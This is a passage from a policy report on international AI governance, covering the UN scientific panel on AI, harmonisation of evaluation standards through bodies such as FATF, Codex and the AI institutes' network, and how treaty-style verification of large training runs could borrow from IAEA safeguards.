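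Reactions to the report outside the UN differed. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai emphasised that it was non-political and did not prescribe policies. Hickok and colleagues, who campaign for AI rules based on human rights, took it as proof of an urgent need for guardrails. Days after it appeared, Britain's foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, called for international cooperation on AI safety and warned against waiting for "an AI equivalent of Hiroshima", according to The Star's *AI poses biggest security challenge of decade, UK's Cooper warns* (2026). It is not clear that the report prompted her. No government is yet known to have changed a policy because of the report, but it came out only five months ago, and the first comprehensive report is not due until 2027.

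### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments, companies, academics and campaigners took part. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador and one of the two co-chairs, told UN News that the Dialogue was the UN's first platform for discussing AI governance. For many countries it is also the only one. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in the other main discussions.

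The Dialogue has no power to decide anything. It lasts two days at most, and the co-chairs write a summary that no government has to accept. In Geneva, Guterres announced a child safety pledge, an AI fund, a training network and a scheme for disclosing AI's environmental effects, but these were his own initiatives. The next session, in New York in 2027, will go a little further, because its co-chairs have to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance.

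This arrangement separates scientific assessment from government discussion, whereas the IPCC combines them. Scientists finish their text first, and governments then discuss it but cannot edit it. The risk is that governments will feel no responsibility for the findings.

### How much say governments should have

Pouget and colleagues foresaw this problem in August 2024, before either body had its present form. They argued that no single process could satisfy everyone. Including more countries would slow it down, and relying on peer-reviewed research would make it miss the newest information, much of which companies hold. A report only about the dangers of advanced AI would also annoy countries that worry more about being left without the technology.

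The paper therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments closely involved, as they are at the IPCC. Independent scientists would produce a narrower one on advanced AI at least once a year, with a permanent home outside the UN. The paper also compared three existing scientific bodies. The table below lists them with the two bodies that assess AI.

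| Body | Subject | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Climate change | Approve the summary line by line |
| Intergovernmental platform on biodiversity (IPBES) | Nature and ecosystems | Help set the scope and approve the summary, usually in less detail |
| UN committee on atomic radiation (UNSCEAR) | Effects of radiation | Supply data and comment on drafts, but do not approve them |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI | Appoint the members and discuss the finished report |
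| International AI Safety Report | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts and may record a dissent |

Governments took only half of this advice. The UN panel most closely resembles the radiation committee, which Pouget and colleagues thought a poor model for AI. They noted that radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions, while AI changes quickly and is closely tied to trade and security. They warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might weaken the treatment of AI risks and still fail to win over governments. There are now two independent reports, both with Bengio in a leading role, but none that governments have approved.

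Even so, the UN's choice looks like the better one for now. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members and objected to its establishment in this form. If the panel had needed American consent to each line of its summary, it would probably have published nothing in 2026. If the United States had not taken part, the other governments could have approved a text, but without the agreement of the country that has most of the computing power. Line-by-line approval is worth its drawbacks when the most important governments are willing to negotiate the wording.

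If the United States and China began to negotiate limits on dangerous models, they would need an agreed account of what such models can do. The UN panel could then ask governments to approve a few pages of key findings and keep the rest of its report independent. Governments might need weeks to agree on such a short text, but they should not need years.

### What a panel cannot see

Scientific panels on AI have less access to evidence than the IPCC does. Universities and public agencies can measure air and sea temperatures themselves, but a frontier model is on a company's servers, and the company decides who may study it. Private firms produced 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025. The UN panel acknowledged that even government experts mostly receive "the testing data that developers choose to share", apart from some legally required disclosures.

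Scientific panels have the least evidence about the models that matter most. A developer that finds a model too dangerous for general release may restrict it to a few users, as Anthropic at first did with its Mythos model because of fears that people would use it to find weaknesses in computer systems. This may well be responsible, but it leaves outside researchers with little to study, and so a panel has little research to review. The General Assembly allowed the UN panel to "consult informally with external experts" but gave it no power to demand documents or tests.

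Companies cooperate to a limited extent. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts of the 2026 safety report. A company's reviewer can correct a mistake about the company's model, but does not have to mention a worrying result that nobody outside the company knows about.

Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries could collect test results and usage data from several companies, remove commercially sensitive information and pass the rest to scientists. Governments could encourage this with reporting duties or legal protection for firms that share information. This would give a panel much better material, but it would not help with a company that refused to share unless that company's own government could compel it to. Access to unreleased models is therefore a matter for monitoring, though a scientific panel can still list what it was unable to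 find out so that governments know which questions to put to developers.

### Whether assessment needs a treaty or a permanent staff

Assessment does not need a treaty, because nobody has to be forced to do anything. Scientists volunteer to review work that is already public, and governments are free to ignore their findings. A treaty would not have removed the American objection either. The United States would have declined to join, and the other countries might still be negotiating.

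The best argument for a treaty is that it would secure funding. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the UN panel "within existing resources" and invited donors to add to them. The panel relied on contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, for its first report. A founding treaty would oblige its members to pay, but the Assembly could achieve much the same by giving the panel a fixed amount in the UN's regular budget, which every member state must already fund.

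A permanent staff is harder to do without. The scientists have other jobs, and a panel that updates its findings through the year needs people who follow the research full time. Three people from the United Nations University and a small team in Gill's office helped to draft and edit the Preliminary Report. Pouget and colleagues considered the British secretariat's expertise a significant advantage for the safety report, and doubted that the UN could easily match it. A larger technical staff would help the UN panel. A new agency would add little, because the staff could work inside an existing organisation, as the IPCC's secretariat does at the World Meteorological Organization.

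The panel's mandate also needs some protection. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference at the session that begins in September 2027, the same year as its first comprehensive report. Governments that dislike the panel's findings could then change its mandate or let it lapse.

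## Harmonising standards and safety frameworks

A scientific panel can compare two laboratories' safety claims only if their tests measured the same thing. When government institutes from several countries began testing AI models together in 2024, they learned that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. Common test methods would help, but they are only one of several things people mean by harmonised AI standards.

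### What countries could harmonise

A technical standard is an agreed document, usually from a standards body, that sets out terms, requirements or ways of working. To address the risk that a model helps someone break into a computer network, a standard might define what counts as a cyberattack capability and require developers to keep records of every test. Countries harmonise technical standards by adopting the same document or by accepting each other's standards as equivalent.

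In this case, a test method would specify which practice networks the model attacks, which tools it has, how many attempts it gets and who marks the results. With a common method, an institute in Tokyo could repeat a test from London and expect a similar score, but the method would not define what score is too high.

Developers answer that question for themselves in their safety frameworks, which are company policies on which capabilities would be too dangerous, how the company will look for them and what it will do if it finds them. One developer might tighten security once a model can help an amateur hacker, while another waits until the model can carry out a whole attack alone. To harmonise their frameworks, the two would have to agree on similar thresholds and on the least a developer must do when a model reaches one. This is much harder than agreeing on a test, because the required measures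 may delay a product.

The European Union's AI Act legally requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Harmonised laws would impose similar duties everywhere. Governments could instead keep different laws but accept each other's checks, as they do with car seats.

### How the Financial Action Task Force works

The fight against money laundering shows how far countries can harmonise their laws without a treaty. The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 with the European Commission and eight other countries. It has no founding treaty, and its secretariat works at the headquarters of the OECD. Its forty Recommendations, which include requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, are not legally binding. More than 200 countries and territories have committed themselves to the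 Recommendations, which become binding on a country's banks once its government writes them into national law.

Countries then evaluate each other. A team of bank supervisors, prosecutors and other specialists from several countries studies the laws of the country under review, visits for about two weeks and interviews officials and bankers. The team rates the laws and, separately, how well they work in practice, so a government cannot earn full marks by passing a law that nobody enforces. The latest round began in late 2025 and will last nearly six years. It puts more weight on practice than earlier rounds did (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Inter-American Development Bank working paper).

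FATF publishes two lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Those on the "grey list" have agreed to a plan to fix these weaknesses, and those on the "black list" are not cooperating. In February 2021 the black list was Iran and North Korea. The grey list had nineteen names, including Pakistan, Panama and Barbados.

Grey-listing gets its force from private banks and does not itself restrict any transaction. Suppose a New York bank handles dollar payments for a small bank in a country that has just been grey-listed. The New York bank now has to check those payments more carefully, and its regulator may fine it if it misses something. If the business brings in little profit, dropping the customer is cheaper. Investors may also treat the list as a quick guide to risk and move their money elsewhere. The political scientist Julia Morse calls this "market enforcement".

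### What grey-listing costs a country

The effect is hard to measure, because FATF lists countries that already have weak institutions, and investors might have left them anyway. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, tried to separate the effect of listing from that of weak institutions, using quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 89 countries, nearly all of them emerging or developing economies. They first tracked capital inflows for four quarters before and after each listing. Inflows were below normal by more than 6 per cent of GDP at the time of listing and later recovered.

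That comparison could not show that the list caused the fall. Interest rates in rich countries, nervous markets or a poor credit rating might also explain it. There were too many possible factors to include, and earlier researchers had disagreed about which ones mattered, so Kida and Paetzold used the lasso, a statistical technique that selects the useful variables and drops the rest. After accounting for these factors, they found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Foreign direct investment, share and bond purchases, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 per cent of GDP. These figures are shares of quarterly GDP, so the loss is much smaller as a share of annual GDP.

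The true effect is probably smaller still, because the lasso can select only from factors that have been measured. An unmeasured factor, such as a corruption scandal, might both cause a listing and drive investors out. Several earlier studies found little or no effect, but Lagarda and Verastegui, using newer methods, estimated that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, mostly in emerging economies. They found that countries regained only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after leaving the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

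The two studies are good evidence that a non-binding list can cost a country real money. Neither was designed to measure whether the list reduces money laundering. Kida and Paetzold left China out of their sample because of its size and other unusual features, so their result does not show how a very large economy would respond.

### How trade law strengthened food standards

Non-binding standards can also gain force from a treaty that others have already made. In 1963 two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, set up the Codex Alimentarius Commission, where governments agree on standards such as how much pesticide may remain on fruit. For three decades a country could ignore a Codex standard without legal consequences.

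This changed in 1995, when a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health took effect. WTO members must base their food safety rules on international standards where these exist, and the agreement names Codex as the source of those standards. If a country's rule conforms to Codex, the WTO presumes that it is lawful. A country may set a stricter rule, but it needs a scientific justification. Codex standards remain voluntary, but departing from them can lead to a trade dispute.

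The United States and Canada soon challenged the European Union at the WTO over its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. Codex had adopted safe limits for several of these hormones in July 1995, and in 1998 the WTO's appeals body found that the EU had not based its ban on a proper risk assessment. The EU kept the ban, and the United States imposed tariffs on more than $100 million worth of European goods a year.

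Governments bargain harder over a technical text once it can be used against them in a trade case. Codex normally looks for consensus, but it adopted the hormone limits by only 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. AI institutes that now discuss test methods quite freely might become more guarded if a trade court could rely on their conclusions.

AI standards could gain legal weight in a similar way. Another WTO agreement, on technical barriers to trade, requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their product rules, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. However, it covers only goods, and most people use frontier models as an online service. A weak international standard could also put safety at risk, because a government that wanted stricter rules might have to defend them in a trade dispute.

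### What the AI institutes have done together

The closest equivalent to a Codex committee for frontier AI is a network of government institutes that began work in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when the members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as reflecting a sharper focus on measurement. The United Kingdom also took over as coordinator.

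Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot, in which the network tested one model on two platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to see how differences in method affected the results. The next exercise, in February 2025, mainly examined whether safety tests work equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

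In July 2025 the members turned to AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Two models acted as agents, and two others judged whether the agents had behaved safely. When people checked the judgements, they disagreed with one judge about 23 per cent of the time and the other about 28 per cent, and found both too lenient in most languages. This is a problem for plans to test models cheaply in dozens of countries, which depend on automated marking.

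Britain led a second set of tests, on cyberattacks. The British, Australian and EU institutes ran the same two benchmarks with the same settings, then each varied some of them. They found the agents had run into software faults on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. A low score may therefore mean that the test was broken, and a government would be making a serious mistake if it took the score as proof of safety. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the full report on the exercise, thus treats the models' scores as less important than the lessons about method.

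The United States took no part in the July exercise, and Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no later exercise. Across the three exercises they examined, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the July exercise, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of them. The same is true of Canada, so money alone does not explain the difference. Automated marking in July was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice the problem in Kiswahili but had little control over the marking tools. If a few institutes write the common methods, the methods may work best for those institutes' own languages and concerns.

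In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on best practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automated marking. Its recommendations include deciding what to measure before starting and checking a sample of the automated marks against human judgement. The guidance is sensible, but it leaves out the areas that matter most for frontier risk: deliberate attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, and how to interpret results. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members intend to work on agents next.

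The network's members have agreed more easily on principles. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight, including clear objectives and repeatable results, but the members had not settled how much evaluators should disclose or how uniform their reports should be. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US institute, said that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, and other members no doubt advocate for their own. A network can manage these competing interests while it discusses measurement, but it would have more trouble if it tried to decide which models are too dangerous to sell.

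### Company reports and management standards

Under the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched in 2023, the G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a common questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks, protect their models and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, submitted the first reports that spring.

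The Hiroshima framework's common questionnaire makes it easier to see which companies describe their outside testing in detail and which are vague. But it harmonises only the questions, not the safety measures, and the OECD does not inspect the companies to check their answers. FATF also began with common rules and self-assessment, but its influence grew once experts from other countries checked the answers and it publicly named the countries that fell short, neither of which happens under the Hiroshima framework.

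The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write technical standards through a joint committee on AI. National standards bodies take part, including those of the United States and China, so the committee is one of the few places where experts from both countries work on the same AI texts. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023 and sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. An independent auditor can certify that a company meets these requirements, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025.

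Such a certificate confirms that a company has procedures for finding and handling risks, and people responsible for them, but not that any particular model is safe. ISO standards also take about three years to write, and several generations of frontier models can appear in that time. The standards therefore suit definitions, record-keeping and management, which change slowly. Test methods for new capabilities need a faster process, such as work through the institutes' network.

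### What the Paris Declaration commits its signers to

The most recent attempt to bring these efforts together is the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, also known as the Paris Call. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories the leaders of nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and the heads of nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). Early press reports gave six countries and ten companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the same numbers but described its list as open to additions.

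*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the following day that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did join the discussions.

The declaration is a non-binding instrument, and its wording varies a good deal in firmness.

| Commitment | Limits in the wording |
|---|---|
| Establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Builds on existing frameworks; no deadline and no body in charge |
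| Publish evaluation results in a standard format | Only "non-sensitive findings" |
| Ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards | Standards that national authorities establish or recognise |
| Developers disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | No "where appropriate", but no audience or deadline either |
| Developers support evaluation by qualified outsiders | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with existing practices |
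| Developers build mechanisms to shut models down | Only operations "within their control", but including training and internal use |

The promise of outside evaluation is the weakest of the developers' commitments. It is qualified by both "where appropriate" and "as appropriate", and developers that already choose their own evaluators can continue to do so. The shutdown promise is firmer because it applies both before and after release and makes no exception for developers that consider a shutdown mechanism inappropriate. The signers also promised to share information about serious incidents but have yet to work out how.

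The sentence on "strict compliance" does little for harmonisation, because two countries with very different standards could both honour it. For Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, the most important national authority is the American government, which has not signed. The text also calls for "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", which allows a stricter reading, but national authorities would have to decide what that means.

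The versions that governments published also differ in wording. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text include verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version does not.

The declaration helps the network of institutes by recognising that it can play a role in making evaluations comparable. Four of the nine signatory countries belong to the network in their own right. However, the declaration provides no new money or staff for the network, and somebody still has to write the common framework.

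### Certifying countries instead of companies

A much more ambitious proposal would attach trade penalties to common standards. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggested an International AI Organization that would certify states, rather than license companies or approve individual models. Each government would regulate the developers in its own territory, and the organisation would check whether that government's laws and oversight met an international minimum.

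Other states would penalise an uncertified country by banning imports of any goods whose supply chains "embody AI" from it. They could also stop exporting specialised AI chips to it. The organisation could make both restrictions a condition of certification, so a government would have to impose them to keep its own certificate.

GovAI's summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, compares the proposed regime with existing arrangements for aviation and shipping. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and audits governments. The United States separately assesses whether foreign aviation authorities meet those standards. When it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until their government had corrected the problems, which took more than two years. The restriction applied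 whether or not the airlines themselves were safe, so they had good reason to press their government for better oversight.

Certifying states would require less access to AI models, which developers and governments guard closely, because international inspectors would mostly examine a regulator's powers, staff and records. A country could also choose its own laws, provided they met the minimum standard. But a captured or timid regulator might look excellent on paper, and outsiders would find its failings hard to detect without seeing some of the models it had approved.

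The import ban would be hard to enforce. A customs officer can see where a car comes from but not whether an engineer used an uncertified country's model to design its brakes. Almost every product may soon involve AI somewhere in its supply chain. A narrower ban on buying AI services directly from developers in uncertified countries would be easier to enforce, though people could still download openly released models. The plan covers only civilian AI, so a government could also move a risky project into its defence ministry.

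### Whether market pressure could reach frontier developers

Evaluators need little pressure to adopt common test methods, because they benefit from using the same ones. Common danger thresholds need more pressure, since they may oblige a developer to give up months of sales. Something like the grey list is attractive for these thresholds because it would avoid the long wait for a treaty.

FATF's experience suggests that public warnings would work best on small and medium-sized countries. If a government tried to attract AI companies by letting them train dangerous models without supervision, a warning could deter investors, chip suppliers and cloud providers. Issuing such warnings would be worthwhile, and may become one of the more useful things an international body could do as more countries acquire large data centres.

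A grey list for AI like FATF's would have little effect on the United States or China. In 2016 FATF's evaluators gave the United States the lowest rating for transparency about who owns its companies, yet it has never been on the grey list. Banks fear FATF's lists partly because they need access to dollars, which American regulators control. Other countries also depend on the United States and China for AI. A government that cut itself off from American models would immediately harm its own firms and hospitals, while American developers would lose one market among many. Barbados could not win such a contest, and it would hurt even the European Union.

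Some other countries have leverage over hardware. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese firms supply essential materials. The Dutch and Japanese governments could in theory withhold these from an uncertified country, but they already coordinate many of their export controls with Washington and seem very unlikely to use this power against the United States. They have already used it against China, which has given the Chinese government a strong reason to build its own supply chain. It also has little reason to trust a certificate that its rivals control.

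Pressure on individual companies is more promising. A bank cannot easily do without American AI altogether, but it can usually replace one developer's model with a similar one from a competitor. If large customers, insurers and public agencies accepted only models that had passed a common independent evaluation, a developer that refused to be evaluated would lose business to those that agreed. This would not require a treaty, but buyers would need an evaluator they trusted and a clear pass mark, and neither exists yet. They would also sometimes have to accept a slightly worse model, which they may not do if their competitors are using the best one.

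A market penalty would not affect a developer that keeps its most powerful model for its own research, because customers cannot refuse a model that is not for sale. The developer's home government could still set conditions, but other countries would have to rely on that government's word unless they could check for themselves.

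## Monitoring risks and verifying commitments

Suppose the United States and China each promise to tell the other before any developer on their territory starts a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations (additions or multiplications). To monitor each other, the two governments would track how many AI chips companies buy, how much electricity data centres use and which runs each side declares. This would not establish whether a particular declaration was true. If a Chinese laboratory reported a run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the limit, American officials would want to verify the figure with evidence that neither the laboratory nor its government controlled, such as readings from sealed equipment that both sides had examined. If the real figure turned out to be 3 × 10²⁶, enforcement would begin, and the United States might suspend its own promise or stop selling chips to the laboratory.

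Monitoring doesn't require a commitment. Health officials track influenza, for example, although no country has undertaken to be free of it. Verification does require one, and it must be precise enough to check. Some commitments are much easier to check than others. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board defines AI verification as independently confirming how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested its safety properly. Inspectors can count chips to help confirm how a system was trained, but they have nothing comparable to count when checking its capabilities or safety testing.

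### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency has the longest experience of this kind of work. In December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an agency that would hold nuclear material and distribute it for peaceful uses such as electricity and medicine. Governments approved its statute in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957. The Agency now has a regular budget of more than €400 million a year and spends over a third of it on checking nuclear material.

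Joining the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does not by itself oblige a country to accept inspections of all its nuclear activities. The Agency's statute lets inspectors check projects that the Agency supports, and others if the countries concerned ask. The general duty comes from a separate agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments signed in 1968 and which took effect in 1970. Its parties, apart from the five that already had nuclear weapons, promise not to acquire them and must let the Agency check all their peaceful nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the Agency but have never joined the treaty. People who want an "IAEA for AI" with similar inspectors are therefore asking for two agreements, one to create the agency and another to require countries to accept its inspections.

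Under the treaty, each state without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the Agency. It then declares the design of its nuclear facilities, the material in each one and every later transfer. Inspectors audit these declarations. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 40 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find only 109.4 kg, they have to decide whether the missing 0.6 kg is a measurement error or a theft. They weigh and sample material, and leave cameras and tamper-evident seals so that they do not have to remeasure everything on the next visit.

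The Agency judges how much missing material matters by its "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for losses during manufacture, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg. A state could turn separated plutonium into a weapon within weeks, so inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month. They cannot always do this by accounting alone. At a large plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the cameras and seals are essential there.

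### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq had signed the treaty and accepted safeguards, and inspectors regularly confirmed that its declared material was where it should be. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to open its nuclear sites, and inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre they had visited about twice a year, but in undeclared buildings they had not entered. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired into the air when inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying away enrichment equipment.

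The inspectors had done their accounting correctly, but it covered only what Iraq chose to declare. In 1997 the Agency's governing board approved a model Additional Protocol to deal with this weakness. States that accept it must also declare activities such as uranium mining, nuclear research and the manufacture of certain equipment, even where no nuclear material is involved. Inspectors may visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or with two hours' notice if they are already there. They can also swab surfaces for traces of undeclared work.

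About 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency into force, but it is a separate agreement that a state may refuse. Iran applied one provisionally from 2016 until February 2021, after which the Agency lost track of how many uranium-enriching centrifuges Iran was making.

North Korea's case shows the limits of verification. In 1992 inspectors analysed samples and concluded that the country had separated plutonium on more occasions than it had declared. They asked to see two waste sites, and North Korea refused. The Agency's board reported the refusal to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. The country tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The inspectors had found the discrepancy in good time, but the response was up to governments with other interests, five of which could veto any action.

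### Sensors without a treaty in force

The test-ban organisation in Vienna is a useful contrast because it operates even though the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty has never entered into force. Its signatories set up a preparatory commission that same year, which now runs more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories around the world. Their instruments pick up ground vibrations, sound waves in the sea and air, and radioactive particles. They detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, including the first, which was far smaller than the Hiroshima bomb.

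This works without binding force because a large explosion sends signals across borders. Thailand or Canada can host a station without North Korea's consent, and in return they receive data from all the other stations. The treaty's strongest tool is on-site inspection, which would be needed when a signal could be either a small test or an earthquake, but no state has a duty to admit inspectors until the treaty takes effect.

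The United States and the Soviet Union had already disagreed over such visits in 1963, while negotiating a complete nuclear test ban. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each government's number reflected how much doubt it would tolerate and how much spying it feared in exchange for certainty, not a scientific calculation. They settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, the ones that required inspectors.

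### What a large training run leaves to see

AI has nothing like a seismic wave, but training a frontier model requires a lot of equipment in one place or in a few connected places. Take the limit of 10²⁶ operations. A good AI chip might manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is less than its advertised maximum because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The run therefore needs

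10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of work by one chip,

or nearly 8,000 years. To finish in 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, a developer has to divide the work among about 29,000 chips. A developer with twice as long would need half as many.

With servers and cooling, each chip might draw around 1.4 kilowatts, so the whole site would need about 40 megawatts, more than 30,000 American homes use. A satellite can photograph the building, its cooling equipment and its electrical substation. The power company, the construction firm and the chip supplier will also know that the site exists. Frontier developers now use far larger sites, which are even harder to hide.

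Knowing that a data centre exists doesn't show what it is used for, because the same 29,000 chips could be answering questions from millions of chatbot users. Governments would need evidence from inside the building to find out. Satellite images can still help with the problem that Iraq exposed by drawing attention to undeclared sites.

### Checking how developers use chips

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines the Agency's methods one by one for lessons about AI. The closest parallel is probably material accounting, with computing time in place of plutonium. A data centre with 50,000 chips of the kind described above can perform about 6.3 × 10²⁶ useful operations in a year. If the operator's verified records leave a sixth of that unaccounted for, the gap is just large enough to hide one run of 10²⁶ operations. At a site with 500,000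 chips, the same run would take up only 1.6 per cent of the year's capacity. Inspectors would face the same problem as at a large plutonium plant, where even a small error in the accounts could conceal the amount they were looking for.

Researchers are working on several ways to produce such records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates some of them by how established they are, mainly to help the United States track where its exported chips end up and who uses them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a recording device on the data connection between a group of chips and the outside world, so nobody has to examine each chip.

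| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Which chips are at a site | Established | Takes many staff and gives only a snapshot |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Which chips are at a site | Relatively established | The auditor sees only what the camera shows |
| Audit of cloud companies | How much computing power each customer received | New | Depends on the provider's records |
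| Recording data that enters and leaves a cluster | Raw evidence to compare with the declared work | Research | Cannot find a cluster that nobody declared |
| Chips that certify their own use | What a chip did, without details of the training method | Research | Both sides have to trust the chip |

Physical inspection could start soonest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes it as "currently deployable", but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. A more demanding regime, with continuous monitoring and the destructive testing of sample chips to look for tampering, is not yet feasible. To pause training now, governments would therefore probably have to shut whole data centres and confirm with satellites and inspectors that they stayed shut, as David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan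 A*. Better tools would let the centres reopen for permitted work. He describes himself as a non-expert, but his reasoning is sound, because it is much easier to see that a data centre is idle than to see what it is computing.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests testing these tools on chip exports first, which would give engineers practical experience before any treaty exists. But this might make China less willing to accept the tools, because Chinese officials have little reason to trust a device that American officials developed to keep chips out of China. Joint development would help. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, discusses how the two countries could build methods that both trust.

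### Secrets that inspectors might learn

A developer's records show the size of a training run, but they could also reveal how the company trains its models, which customers it serves or whether its government has a secret project at the same site. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes an ideal scheme as one that would prove to one country that another was following the rules while keeping both countries' most important secrets safe.

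Daley imagines an American-Chinese agreement much like the one at the start of this section. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with chip inventories. If it found a discrepancy, it could request a visit under agreed restrictions. The two governments would decide beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

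According to Daley, each improvement can make another problem worse. With better AI tools, analysts can detect more cheating from the same records, but they can also infer more of the other side's secrets. Each government then has a reason to hand over less. That leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand still more intrusive checks.

His agreement would only require countries to announce training runs in advance, which makes it easier to accept than a cap on training. Even so, he admits that a country with a decisive lead might refuse. The leader would give up an advantage by announcing its next run, while a country that is behind would get a useful warning. A good verification method can let countries act on a shared interest in cooperating, but it cannot create that interest.

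Some promises would be hard to verify even between willing governments. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concludes that there are workable ways to verify international AI agreements, but that detailed rules on mobile devices containing AI, such as weapons, face severe political obstacles. A country might let foreign inspectors into a commercial data centre, but it is unlikely to let them examine its drones.

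### What chips do not reveal

Monitoring AI differs most clearly from monitoring nuclear material once training is over. A finished model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. An inspector can notice the theft of 8 kg of plutonium because the owner has 8 kg less, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Good security can make copying less likely, but an inventory of chips will not show where all the copies are.

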